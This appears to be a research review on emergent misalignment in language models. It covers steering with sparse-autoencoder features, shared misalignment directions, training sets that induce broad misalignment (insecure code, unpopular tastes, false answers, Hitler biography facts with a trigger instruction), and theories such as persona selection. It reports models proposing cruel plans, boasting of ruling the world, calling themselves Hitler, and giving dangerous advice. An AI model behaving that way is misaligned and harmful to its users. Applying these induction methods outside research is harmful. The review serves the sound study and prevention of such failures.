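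They ranked features by how much their activity changed in training and found that most of the top 200 had no obvious connection to morality. Many reflected the layout of prompts or conversations. Among the rest, the same themes appeared in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. They read the feature descriptions, picked about 30 promising features per model and steered the benign models with each one.

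| Model | Misalignment after harmful fine-tuning (medical, legal, security) | Features tested | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9%, 23.8%, 27.1% | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7%, 21.3%, 26.7% | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5%, 16.7%, 18.8% | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0%, 25.4%, 27.1% | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |

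The 62% came from a Gemma 3 feature that is active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. When steered with this feature, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. This resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Of the three strongest features in Gemma 2, one led to boasts about ruling the world, another to moralising about gender, and the third to calls for mass action.

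Strong enough steering can disrupt any model, so for every model except Gemma 3, Vetter and colleagues also tested 50 features drawn at random from the same pool of 200 strongly shifted features. The random features' best misalignment rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, depending on the model, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by description. Choosing by description clearly helped, although about 80% of the chosen features still did not induce misalignment.

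### A large shift does not mean a large effect

The random features had all shifted strongly too, but almost none of them had any effect when used for steering. Among the chosen features, the size of the shift also did not predict the effect of steering. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise had the fourth- or fifth-largest shift in all three fields, but steering with it produced a misalignment rate of only 10.4%. The feature for boasts about ruling the world ranked 174th, 74th and 330th in the three fields, but produced a rate above 30%. Qwen's most effective feature, which is active on claims that the end justifies the means, ranked 107th in law and only 1,430th in security.

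A simple model shows how this can happen. If effects add up, a feature contributes roughly

Δᵢ × eᵢ

to the change in behaviour, where eᵢ is the effect of moving one unit along the feature. A feature with a shift of 0.5 and an effect of 0.1 per unit contributes 0.05. Another with a shift of only 0.1 but an effect of 2 contributes 0.2, four times as much. Comparing activations gives Δᵢ and leaves eᵢ unknown.

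A developer who measured spillover only by how much features shifted, and flagged the ten that shifted most, would mostly be flagging changes in formatting. However, Vetter and colleagues steered only with features that had shifted a lot in at least one field, so features with large shifts could still be more likely to matter than features that barely moved.

Steering often pushes a model much further along a feature than training did, so it shows that the feature can cause misalignment, but not that it did so in a particular fine-tuned model. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned model tests this more directly. In Gemma 2, subtracting the world-ruling feature cut the misalignment rate to below 1% in all three fields. In Gemma 3, subtracting a feature for science fiction about AI and dystopia cut the misalignment rate in the medical field from 35.0% to 4.2%, although adding the same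 feature to a benign model had produced a rate of only 4.4%.

The reverse occurred with Qwen's most effective feature for inducing misalignment, which reduced the medical rate to 4.2% but left the legal rate at 17.9%, close to the original 21.3%. How well a feature induces misalignment therefore poorly predicts how much a fine-tuned model depends on it.

Vetter and colleagues also found features that harmful training had suppressed. Steering with a Llama feature for statements about being an assistant lowered the medical rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, and steering with one for polite uncertainty lowered Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%. These results agree with OpenAI's. But the random-feature test covered only attempts to induce misalignment, so it is unclear how much steering with a random feature at the same strength would have reduced these rates.

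### Tracing the features to web documents

If these features existed before fine-tuning, the models must have learned them from their earlier training text. The developers have not published that text, so Vetter and colleagues used one million web pages from an open collection as a stand-in. For each of 23 features that had induced misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activity.

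The top pages for some features were about villains, often from fan sites, while those for others described coercion and control. The sarcasm features were active on mocking pages about almost any subject. In 21 of 23 cases, fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 pages increased that feature's activity, as expected.

Vetter and colleagues then tested whether such text also causes misalignment. They chose three features and prepared the documents in two ways. In one version, a language model wrote a question to fit each document, and GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter while keeping the document's content and tone. In the other, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Random documents served as a control for both. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 with 1,000 examples and the higher learning rate. The last column is calculated from the other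 two.

| Training data | Misaligned, of all answers | Incoherent | Misaligned, of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, chosen by feature | 4.6% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
| Human-written, random | 1.7% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Synthetic, based on documents chosen by feature | 10.4% | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| Synthetic, based on random documents | 4.0% | 8.8% | 4.3% |

The topic of the source documents clearly matters for the synthetic data. The rate of misaligned answers was 10.4% after training on synthetic answers that drew on documents about villains, and 4.0% after training on ones that drew on random pages. Across two models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high for the chosen documents. The features also carried over between models. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time after training on synthetic answers based on documents selected using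 Gemma 3's feature.

However, topic alone was not enough to induce coherent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the human-written documents did not induce it, and that the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text must play an important part. The question-and-answer layout itself is the less likely explanation, because the human-written documents in this experiment also came with a question. They differed from the model-written text in who wrote them and in whether they were written as answers.

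The human-written test is also less decisive than it looks, because the published rates divide by all answers, including incoherent ones. Among coherent answers only, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 6.7% with human-written documents about villains, two and a half times the rate with random pages. The same calculation for Gemma 2 gives 8.6% with the villain documents and 11.1% with random pages, which suggests that too few coherent answers remained for a useful comparison. At a learning rate ten times lower, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 2.5% with human-written documents and 2.1% with synthetic ones. The synthetic documents produced a higher rate only under stronger training, when the human-written text was making the models incoherent.

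Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-4o. When the model lightly rewrote human-written training data, often with barely noticeable changes, models fine-tuned on the rewritten data were less incoherent and less misaligned. This may be because text unlike a model's own writing disrupts its fluency, while model-written text changes what it says without making it less fluent. A test with human experts writing harmful answers to users' questions would help separate the effects of authorship and format, but nobody seems to have run one.

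The pages about villains moved the targeted features without producing a coherent villain persona. A document's effect on a feature can therefore differ from its effect on behaviour, which limits how well methods that screen training data by feature activity alone can predict spillover.

### Whether different fine-tunes move the same way

Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that misaligned fine-tunes all move a model in the same direction, which would let researchers monitor one direction instead of searching a long list of features. They computed the direction as the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations on its misaligned answers and on its aligned ones. Wang and colleagues report that adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and that ablating it from several other misaligned models made them more aligned. Directions from models trained on different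 datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

Independent work supports this for similar training sets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. On an index where 1 means identical movement, the three scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Three of the five heads most linked to misalignment were the same in all three fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model.

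All of these datasets consist of bad advice, and the agreement does not hold outside that group. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted directions from models trained on data in other formats. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the mean cosine was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. They also rewrote the bad medical advice as short programs that returned the same advice. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from this version had a cosine of 0.46 with the original medical direction, although only the format had changed.

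The two directions also affected behaviour differently. OLMo trained on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Ablating its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28%. A defence based on the insecure-code direction would therefore have more than tripled this model's misalignment rate. The experiment covers one model and one pair of datasets, and Li and colleagues do not compare it with ablating a random direction, so it is a counterexample to a universal direction but little more.

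*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. It attributed the apparent ease of realigning a model largely to differences in the length of the training answers. A direction extracted from good and bad answers could also pick up differences in length.

### Whether the directions exist before fine-tuning

The autoencoder results suggest that models have directions for misaligned personas before narrow training. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, before any assistant training, so the toxic persona feature must have been present in that model in some form. Studies of earlier training stages provide more direct evidence.

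In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 saved stages of OLMo-3-7B's initial training. An unfinished model cannot follow an instruction to be evil, so they gave it descriptions of a character called Alex, who meant to cause harm, and let it continue the story. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour. The earliest usable vectors came after 0.22% of the initial training. Before that, the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work, so the directions may have formed earlier.

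These early vectors also steered the finished assistant, which suggests that assistant training changed how readily the model expresses the personas but did not replace their directions. The directions did shift during initial training, and the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of it. The humour vector developed slowly and was barely usable even at the end of initial training. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

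In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a persona direction between two Qwen2.5 models that share only their initial training. The transplanted direction induced misalignment in 2.83% of answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is real but small, so much of such a direction's effect may depend on a model's later training.

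None of these studies measured a link between an evil direction and a training task. Nadaf came closer by running identical replies through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four fields, including coding, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. The sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give less than 0.001. The model therefore represented a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor in partly the same way before anyone fine-tuned it on bad examples of either.

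Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared directions from its activations at every step. The misalignment rate was 0%, compared with 27.7% in normal training and 27.5% when he removed random directions instead. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. These results are some of the best evidence that movement along an existing direction causes the broad change. However, the model trained without these directions also did not learn to give bad advice in the training field, so the intervention may have prevented the narrow learning that would otherwise have generalized. The results also come from a single model.

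### Diagnosis after training and prediction before it

Most of this evidence is about diagnosis. Researchers need the fine-tuned model to compute a feature's shift, and by then they could also just ask it questions. A diagnosis can still be valuable if it reveals a problem that doesn't show up in the model's answers, as the toxic persona feature did when 5% of the training data was bad. When Wang and colleagues write that the feature can "predict" misalignment, they mean that it can detect misalignment early in a model that has already been fine-tuned.

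They also tested a version that does not require knowing what to look for, measuring the shifts on the fine-tuning data instead of on prompts designed to bring out misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still had shifts among the 100 largest. Someone reading through the feature descriptions could have noticed them, but would still have needed steering and a test for the bad behaviour to confirm that they mattered.

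Some studies have made predictions before training, but only for individual questions. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts lay from the training data. Fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict scores on particular questions afterwards. These methods help show which questions will get misaligned answers once a dataset causes misalignment, but a developer choosing between datasets needs to know which ones will cause it.

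Nadaf calculated how the first step of training on a dataset would change the model's preference for misaligned replies over aligned ones, without carrying out the rest of the training. Across questions, this measure correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes that later occurred, mostly because some questions are easy to shift with any training. But it failed across datasets, where ordinary, harmless chat data scored higher (0.0233) than insecure code (0.0192). A developer using it to screen datasets would have rejected the chat data first.

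## Training sets built to show which feature spreads

Insecure code differs from ordinary chat data in that it can cause harm, suggests an assistant that is hiding something, and is unlike what the model would normally write. Any of these features could have the value association that causes the spillover. To tell them apart, researchers build training sets that differ in one feature and compare the resulting models. These experiments measure behaviour, not activations, but they show which features an association test or a probe should cover.

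### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code requested for teaching, and neither caused broad misalignment. The secure-code result means that neither the coding format nor fine-tuning itself explains the spillover. The teaching result shows that harmful content is not enough, because the assistant's answers were the same insecure code and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues attribute the difference to intent, since a vulnerability implies bad intent only when the user didn't request it. They also tried data from research on jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests, and it did not produce the effect.

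The models trained on teaching requests still learned the narrow task. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data.

But the teaching request may have confined the broader change to prompts about teaching instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching version. The misalignment rate was close to zero on the standard eight questions. When they added a note to the same questions about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone did not cause the increase. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so the effect also depends on the model.

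Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example reduces misalignment on ordinary questions. This second result complicates the explanation based on intent, because if an innocent purpose prevents spillover, a malicious one should make it worse. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models with this instruction and found that misalignment returned under harmless instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking". Any prompt that gives a reason for the bad code, innocent or malicious, may keep the model from associating it with the assistant's usual character.

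Betley and colleagues also produced the effect without code, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on number sequences with bad connotations, such as 666. A list of numbers harms nobody and gives no bad advice, so bad connotations alone can apparently produce the effect. However, Dubiński and colleagues point out that this misalignment was conditional, meaning that it appeared only when a prompt contained cues from the training data.

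A score of zero on the standard questions is weak evidence that a feature has no value association. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

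### Unpopular tastes

Data can also cause misalignment without containing anything harmful. The best-known example is *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025), a small study posted on a forum. Woodruff had noticed that models fine-tuned on medical disinformation, lies or cheating tended to express preferences for art and music that most people dislike. To test whether training on unpopular tastes could in turn cause misalignment, Woodruff built a training set in which users ask open-ended questions about taste and the assistant names something unpopular, such as out-of-tune recorder solos.

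After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the standard questions on average. The main control used popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, and caused notably less misalignment. Woodruff then lengthened the answers so that the assistant could explain its taste, and varied how strongly it expressed the preference. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when they were explained at length and stated mildly. The results also held in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Gupta and colleagues later found a rate of 5.88% in Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the effect is real but varies in size.

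Woodruff concludes that unpopularity is the cause. The ablations rule out brevity, forcefulness and the mere act of stating a preference, but they don't separate unpopular tastes from unusual ones, since a taste that few people share also rarely appears in a model's training text. The set of preferences may also over-represent tastes linked to misalignment, because Woodruff started from tastes that misaligned models had expressed and then asked Claude Sonnet 4 for more like them. A random sample of unpopular tastes would better test the effect of unpopularity in general.

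Li and colleagues provide some evidence from inside a model, Qwen2.5-32B. The misalignment direction from training on unpopular tastes had a mean cosine of 0.80 with the direction from training on bad medical advice, even though the two datasets share no subject matter. But when the researchers rewrote the tastes as short programs that returned the same sentences, the cosine with the medical direction fell to −0.12.

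Format also affected behaviour. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical and aesthetic data as code and the insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. It fell both when data was converted to code and when code was converted to advice, so the code format cannot be the only reason. Perhaps the rewriting weakened the data, for example by making the answers less natural. Either way, a dataset's subject and moral content do not fully determine how far its effects spread.

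### Scatological answers and the strength of training

Another forum experiment, which its author describes as an afternoon's work, tested whether training on crude but harmless answers would have the same effect. Claude wrote 200 questions and answers on everyday subjects, with every answer involving excrement, and the author fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on them. Harmful answers to the standard questions were rare, but more common than before fine-tuning and more common than in a control model trained on ordinary answers to the same 200 questions. In these harmful answers, the model asked for instructions on hacking a government database and advised mixing household cleaning products, among other things. The post plots the judge's scores but doesn't give a misalignment rate. The closest available figure is the 4.52% that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B with similar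 data.

The author later raised a problem with the control. A model's training loss measures how improbable it finds the training answers:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token, and the loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural. A loss of 6 nats corresponds to a typical token probability of e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, and a loss of 3 nats to 5%. During training, the loss fell from about 6 nats to about 1 on the scatological data, and from about 3 to about 1 on the control. Some of the extra misalignment could come from the larger change that the scatological data made to the model, regardless of what the data was about.

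A later rewording of the data provides some evidence that a high initial loss is not enough to cause misalignment. Another forum user rewrote the answers in the language of non-dualism, a contemplative tradition that denies any separation between self and world, and kept the references to excrement. The initial loss on this data was about 7 nats, higher than on the original, yet the trained model gave fewer harmful answers.

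The rewording is weaker evidence on whether crudeness matters. As a reader objected, the model seems to have learned the contemplative style rather than the crude theme. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it replied that power is an illusion. A model that answers everything this way will rarely sound malicious. The second author also tried improving the style of the answers without the non-dual language, and harmful outputs persisted.

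Judges can also mistake offensive style for bad values. In a third informal experiment, the author fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,000 factual answers with added swearing. The judge marked down harmless answers because they were profane, even after the author told it to ignore profanity. Of the 75 answers it rated worst, the author considered only ten malicious and two merely selfish. Counting the other 63 as misaligned would have inflated the misalignment rate.

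Ordinary data can have this problem too. A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, reports that several benign datasets appeared to cause emergent misalignment in the small model Qwen3-4B under the usual scoring. Reading the answers showed that this scoring had overestimated the effect. Domingues and colleagues used stricter scoring and matched controls, which paired the prompts from 12 of their 13 misalignment datasets with sound answers. Across eight open models, these controls caused almost no misalignment. The misalignment rate for a dataset of odd but harmless answers is hard to interpret without a control of this kind.

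### Answers that the model does not believe

Researchers can vary a dataset of false answers by how wrong the answers are. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studied false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The team prompted a model to answer questions incorrectly, then to rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version, and the team sorted them into five levels. For example, an answer at the lowest level puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest says it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

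The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B. In mathematics, the misalignment rate on unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to more than 60% after training on the worst, with little loss of general ability. Correct answers served as controls in every field. The lower the original model's measured belief in the answers, the more misaligned the trained model became, with correlations above 0.8 on the standard questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B.

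They trace the effect to what they call internal inconsistency. The fine-tuned model wrote false answers, but it still gave the correct answer a higher probability than a false one when it had to choose between them. The training may therefore have taught the model to state things it represents as untrue, which resembles lying.

The five levels alone cannot establish this, because less believable answers are also stranger and look more like deliberate mockery. Any two features that increase steadily across five levels will correlate strongly.

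A second experiment comes closer to isolating belief. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the model strongly preferred to a false alternative, and built two false datasets for each. To produce the "instructed" version, they told a model to assert the false fact without admitting that it was false. For the "immersive" version, they described a world in which the fact was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the trained model saw only questions and answers. A truthfulness probe then measured how much of the original belief had survived:

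surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

Suppose true statements score 2 on average before training, false ones score −1, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The margin is 3 / 1.5 = 2. If the averages after training are 1.2 and 0.6, the surviving belief is 0.4. A negative value means the false fact has displaced the true one.

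Among models trained on the instructed version, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96, excluding one outlier about Pluto. The immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed version for 11 of the 12 facts. If both versions were equally likely to cause less misalignment, the immersive version would do so for at least 11 facts about 0.3% of the time.

Both versions teach the same false fact, so falsehood alone cannot explain the difference. Surviving belief does not fully explain it either, because instructed models were more misaligned than immersive models with the same belief score. The wording also differed enough for a simple word-count classifier to tell the datasets apart. Belief is therefore a plausible cause, but its effect has not yet been isolated. Content filters and persona-vector projections did not show which version would cause more misalignment,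 which is a problem for any forecast based on the training data.

### Facts that point to a person or a period

Narrow training can also change a model's apparent identity. In December 2025, Betley and co-authors used the term "weird generalization" for broad changes caused by narrow and often harmless data. For example, training on outdated bird names, which are harmless, made a model answer unrelated questions as if it belonged to an earlier era, without shifting it towards evil.

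Another dataset from the same work contains 90 questions with answers that fit the life of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer is innocuous, and none names him. The full training set adds 3,000 ordinary examples and attaches a distinctive formatting instruction to the 90 questions. Dubiński and colleagues report that when a prompt included this instruction, GPT-4.1 trained on the set called itself Hitler 31% of the time and had a misalignment rate of 11%. Without the instruction, it behaved normally.

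In a forum study, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts alone. The model answered biographical questions as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% of the time after five.

Berczi and colleagues also put the facts about Hitler in a prompt, without fine-tuning. About six were enough for Llama 3.3 70B to identify as Hitler half the time. With more facts, its alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, though on a broader set of 38 questions it fell only to 74. Facts about American presidents led to president-related answers 40% to 60% of the time. Bird names had almost no effect in a prompt, even with 90 examples. Data about German cities or Israeli dishes also had almost no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out only a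 persona that is well represented in the model's earlier training text. Since bird names do have an effect in fine-tuning, testing a dataset in a prompt first could miss some of the associations that training would bring out.

Cues about who is speaking also influence the effect of training on insecure code. In conference slides, Betley and colleagues compared two ways of labelling the speakers when fine-tuning a base model.

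| Training data | Code written by "User_2" | Code written by "Assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 1.6% misaligned | 2.6% misaligned |
| Insecure code | 5.6% misaligned | 58.2% misaligned |

The same insecure code raised the rate by 4 percentage points when the data presented it as another user's work, and by almost 56 when the data presented it as the assistant's. A cosine between insecure code and a moral direction would not show this difference unless the researcher measured the code in the exact conversation format used for training.

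### Telling the candidate features apart

Each of the proposed features has at least one result that counts against it as the only cause.

| Candidate feature | Result that it cannot explain alone |
|---|---|
| Harm | Unpopular tastes harm nobody but cause misalignment |
| Bad intent | An openly malicious instruction reduces misalignment on ordinary questions |
| Social disapproval | Wrong arithmetic breaks no taboo, yet produced rates above 60% |
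| Abnormality | The non-dual answers had a higher initial loss but caused less harm |
| Contradiction of belief | Unpopular tastes contradict no known fact |
| Identity cues | Wrong sums point to no particular person or period |

Either several features carry value associations, or the datasets share a broader feature that nobody has yet varied separately. The evidence for the six features is also uneven. Intent has the cleanest comparison, because the teaching control changes the request but keeps the assistant's answers the same. Disapproval and abnormality are the hardest to separate, and much of the evidence for them comes from forum studies with one main dataset each.

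Identity and belief also overlap. First-person biographical statements such as "I was born in Austria" are true of Hitler but contradict what a language model has learned about itself. Third-person questions about Hitler, with the same facts as answers, would keep the information and remove the contradiction.

Readers of Woodruff's post proposed several tests that would separate disapproval from other features. One would ask the fine-tuned model questions where the ethical opinion is unpopular, such as whether the advice to follow one's passion is overrated. The association would be with unpopularity if the model still gave the unpopular answer, and with evil if it switched to the popular one. Another test would place the same tastes in a community where they are normal, such as a doom metal forum, so that the unpopular answer becomes the expected one. A third would have the assistant sound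 embarrassed about its taste, to test whether misalignment depends on a wish to provoke.

Abnormality needs a control with the same initial loss, which none of the aesthetic or scatological experiments had. A researcher could measure the original model's loss on many harmless answers and select a set that matches the unusual data. Crossing the two features would be more informative still. Suppose that four training sets, matched for topic and length, produced these invented misalignment rates:

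| | Expected wording | Surprising wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 1% | 6% |
| Harmful answers | 11% | 31% |

Surprising wording adds 5 points when the answers are harmless and 20 when they are harmful. An experiment with only one kind of answer would not have shown this difference.

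## Competing explanations of why the change spreads

Varying the training data can show which features lead to spillover, but not why learning one of them changes a model in other areas. The value-association hypothesis offers a geometric explanation, in which strengthening a feature also strengthens nearby harmful features. Minegishi and colleagues found that features of data that causes misalignment lie closer to harmful features than features of other data do. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random did.

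Other researchers attribute the spread to the character that the model infers from its training, or to how fine-tuning works in general. Several of these explanations could be true at once. They matter here because they have different implications for whether a measurement made before training should predict what happens afterwards.

### Training as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate many characters as they learn to predict text, because continuing a novel or a forum thread requires representing who is speaking and what they want. Later training refines one of these characters, the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like.

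An assistant that inserts vulnerabilities without being asked is unlikely to be both competent and ethical. The forum version of *The persona selection model* suggests that it might instead be malicious, intent on sabotaging users, or generally sarcastic. Training on insecure code makes these characters more probable, and they would also behave badly outside programming.

The idea follows the form of Bayes' rule:

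P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character)

Suppose a malicious assistant is initially 1,000 times less probable than a competent one, but twice as likely to write each insecure answer in the training set. Ten answers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally probable. In the version of the dataset where users ask for insecure code for a class, both characters are equally likely to write it, so the answers don't change the odds. This would explain why that version causes so little misalignment on ordinary questions. Real fine-tuning may not follow this calculation exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of this view.

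The same explanation also fits results unrelated to harm. The model trained on old bird names gave 38 as the number of US states, as a person from the 19th century might. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, with no examples of German answers. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German. Training on facts about a character can therefore change a model's behaviour without any examples of that behaviour.

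Nadaf tested the idea more directly by calculating the first training step on identical insecure code, once with ordinary requests and once with teaching requests. Both steps made misaligned replies more probable, but the step with ordinary requests had the stronger effect for 69% of the groups of test questions. The code was the same, so the requests must have caused this difference. However, the difference was only about 7% of the movement that both steps shared, and it did not appear in behaviour. After training, models trained with ordinary requests gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained with teaching requests 4.5% to 8.0%.

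Two of Nadaf's other tests also gave this explanation little support. If training is evidence about character, bad advice in four fields should be stronger evidence than bad advice in one. The misalignment rate was 26.9% for four fields and averaged 15.4% for single fields, but this difference could be due to chance. Nadaf also looked for directions along which the model's character could change with almost no harm to its predictions, which would explain why its character changes so easily. But the loss curved about seven times as sharply along the persona directions as along random ones.

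Persona selection can also explain almost any change in behaviour after the fact, because someone can think of a character who would behave that way. The explanation is easier to test if researchers name the character before training. For example, they could build one dataset of careless bugs typical of beginners and another of equally harmful bugs that always help an attacker, with no labels in either. Persona selection predicts that a model trained on the first dataset will become broadly incompetent, while one trained on the second will become broadly malicious.

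If this account is right, a strong value association should predict spillover, but only if researchers measure what an answer implies about the assistant who gives it. To do that, they need the whole conversation, including the request. The association would correspond to the factor of two in the calculation above. Its effect would also depend on the initial probability of each character, so the same association could have different effects in different models.

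### Damage to the model's characters

Persona selection assumes that the model can still play its characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages this ability. In this collapse, the representations that keep characters apart deteriorate, and concepts such as "assistant", "helpful" and "malicious" may then merge.

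Costa and Vicente fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on secure and insecure code. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per question for each character.

Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. The answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente define robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers. It fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, which means the spread quadrupled, and by 60% after secure code. Most of the fall in robustness therefore also occurs with harmless training, although the models trained on insecure code were more likely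 to change an answer by two or more points.

A general loss of ability does not seem to explain these changes. None of the four models scored clearly lower on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o still answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple lookup task that required the same kind of short answer.

To look for damage inside one of the Qwen models, Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente used a summary called the participation ratio. They gave the model 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many directions carried the differences between the resulting activations:

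participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Here each λ is the variance along one of the main directions in which the characters differ. With four equal variances, the ratio is 4. With variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 100/52, or about 1.9, because most of the variation lies along one direction. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged, so such a shift alone could not explain a fall in the ratio.

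At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, and about 3.5% lower in the secure-code model. But averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point. Costa and Vicente trained only one model on each dataset, so the gap at the final layer might not recur in another run.

Without a character to play, most of the insecure-code models rated every kind of moral concern highly on the questionnaires, which a simple switch to a villain would not predict. But the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters. Fine-tuning therefore did not just reproduce the characters that Costa and Vicente tested, though it could have selected others.

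Collapse could make a value association less useful for prediction, because a dataset might cause misalignment by blurring many characters even if its content has no strong link to villainy. But concepts that already lie close together might merge first, in which case the association would still help with prediction. Collapse alone also does not explain why misaligned models talk about crime and domination instead of becoming erratic.

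Costa and Vicente propose a way to distinguish collapse from persona selection. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. If the assistant still became misaligned while the other characters stayed distinct and consistent, then emergent misalignment would not require collapse.

### A broad rule that is easier to learn

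A model trained only on bad medical advice could fit that data by learning to give bad medical advice or by learning to give harmful answers to everything. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that models can learn the narrow behaviour but that ordinary training favours the broad one.

They obtained the narrow version by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model:

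total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × KL divergence from the original model

KL divergence measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A broad change increases the penalty, so training favors narrower changes.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions. The broad one had a lower loss, and perturbing it did less harm to its fit to the training data. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data. According to the summary of this work in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the broad solution needs a smaller change to the weights, and a little further training without the penalty is enough for misalignment to spread again.

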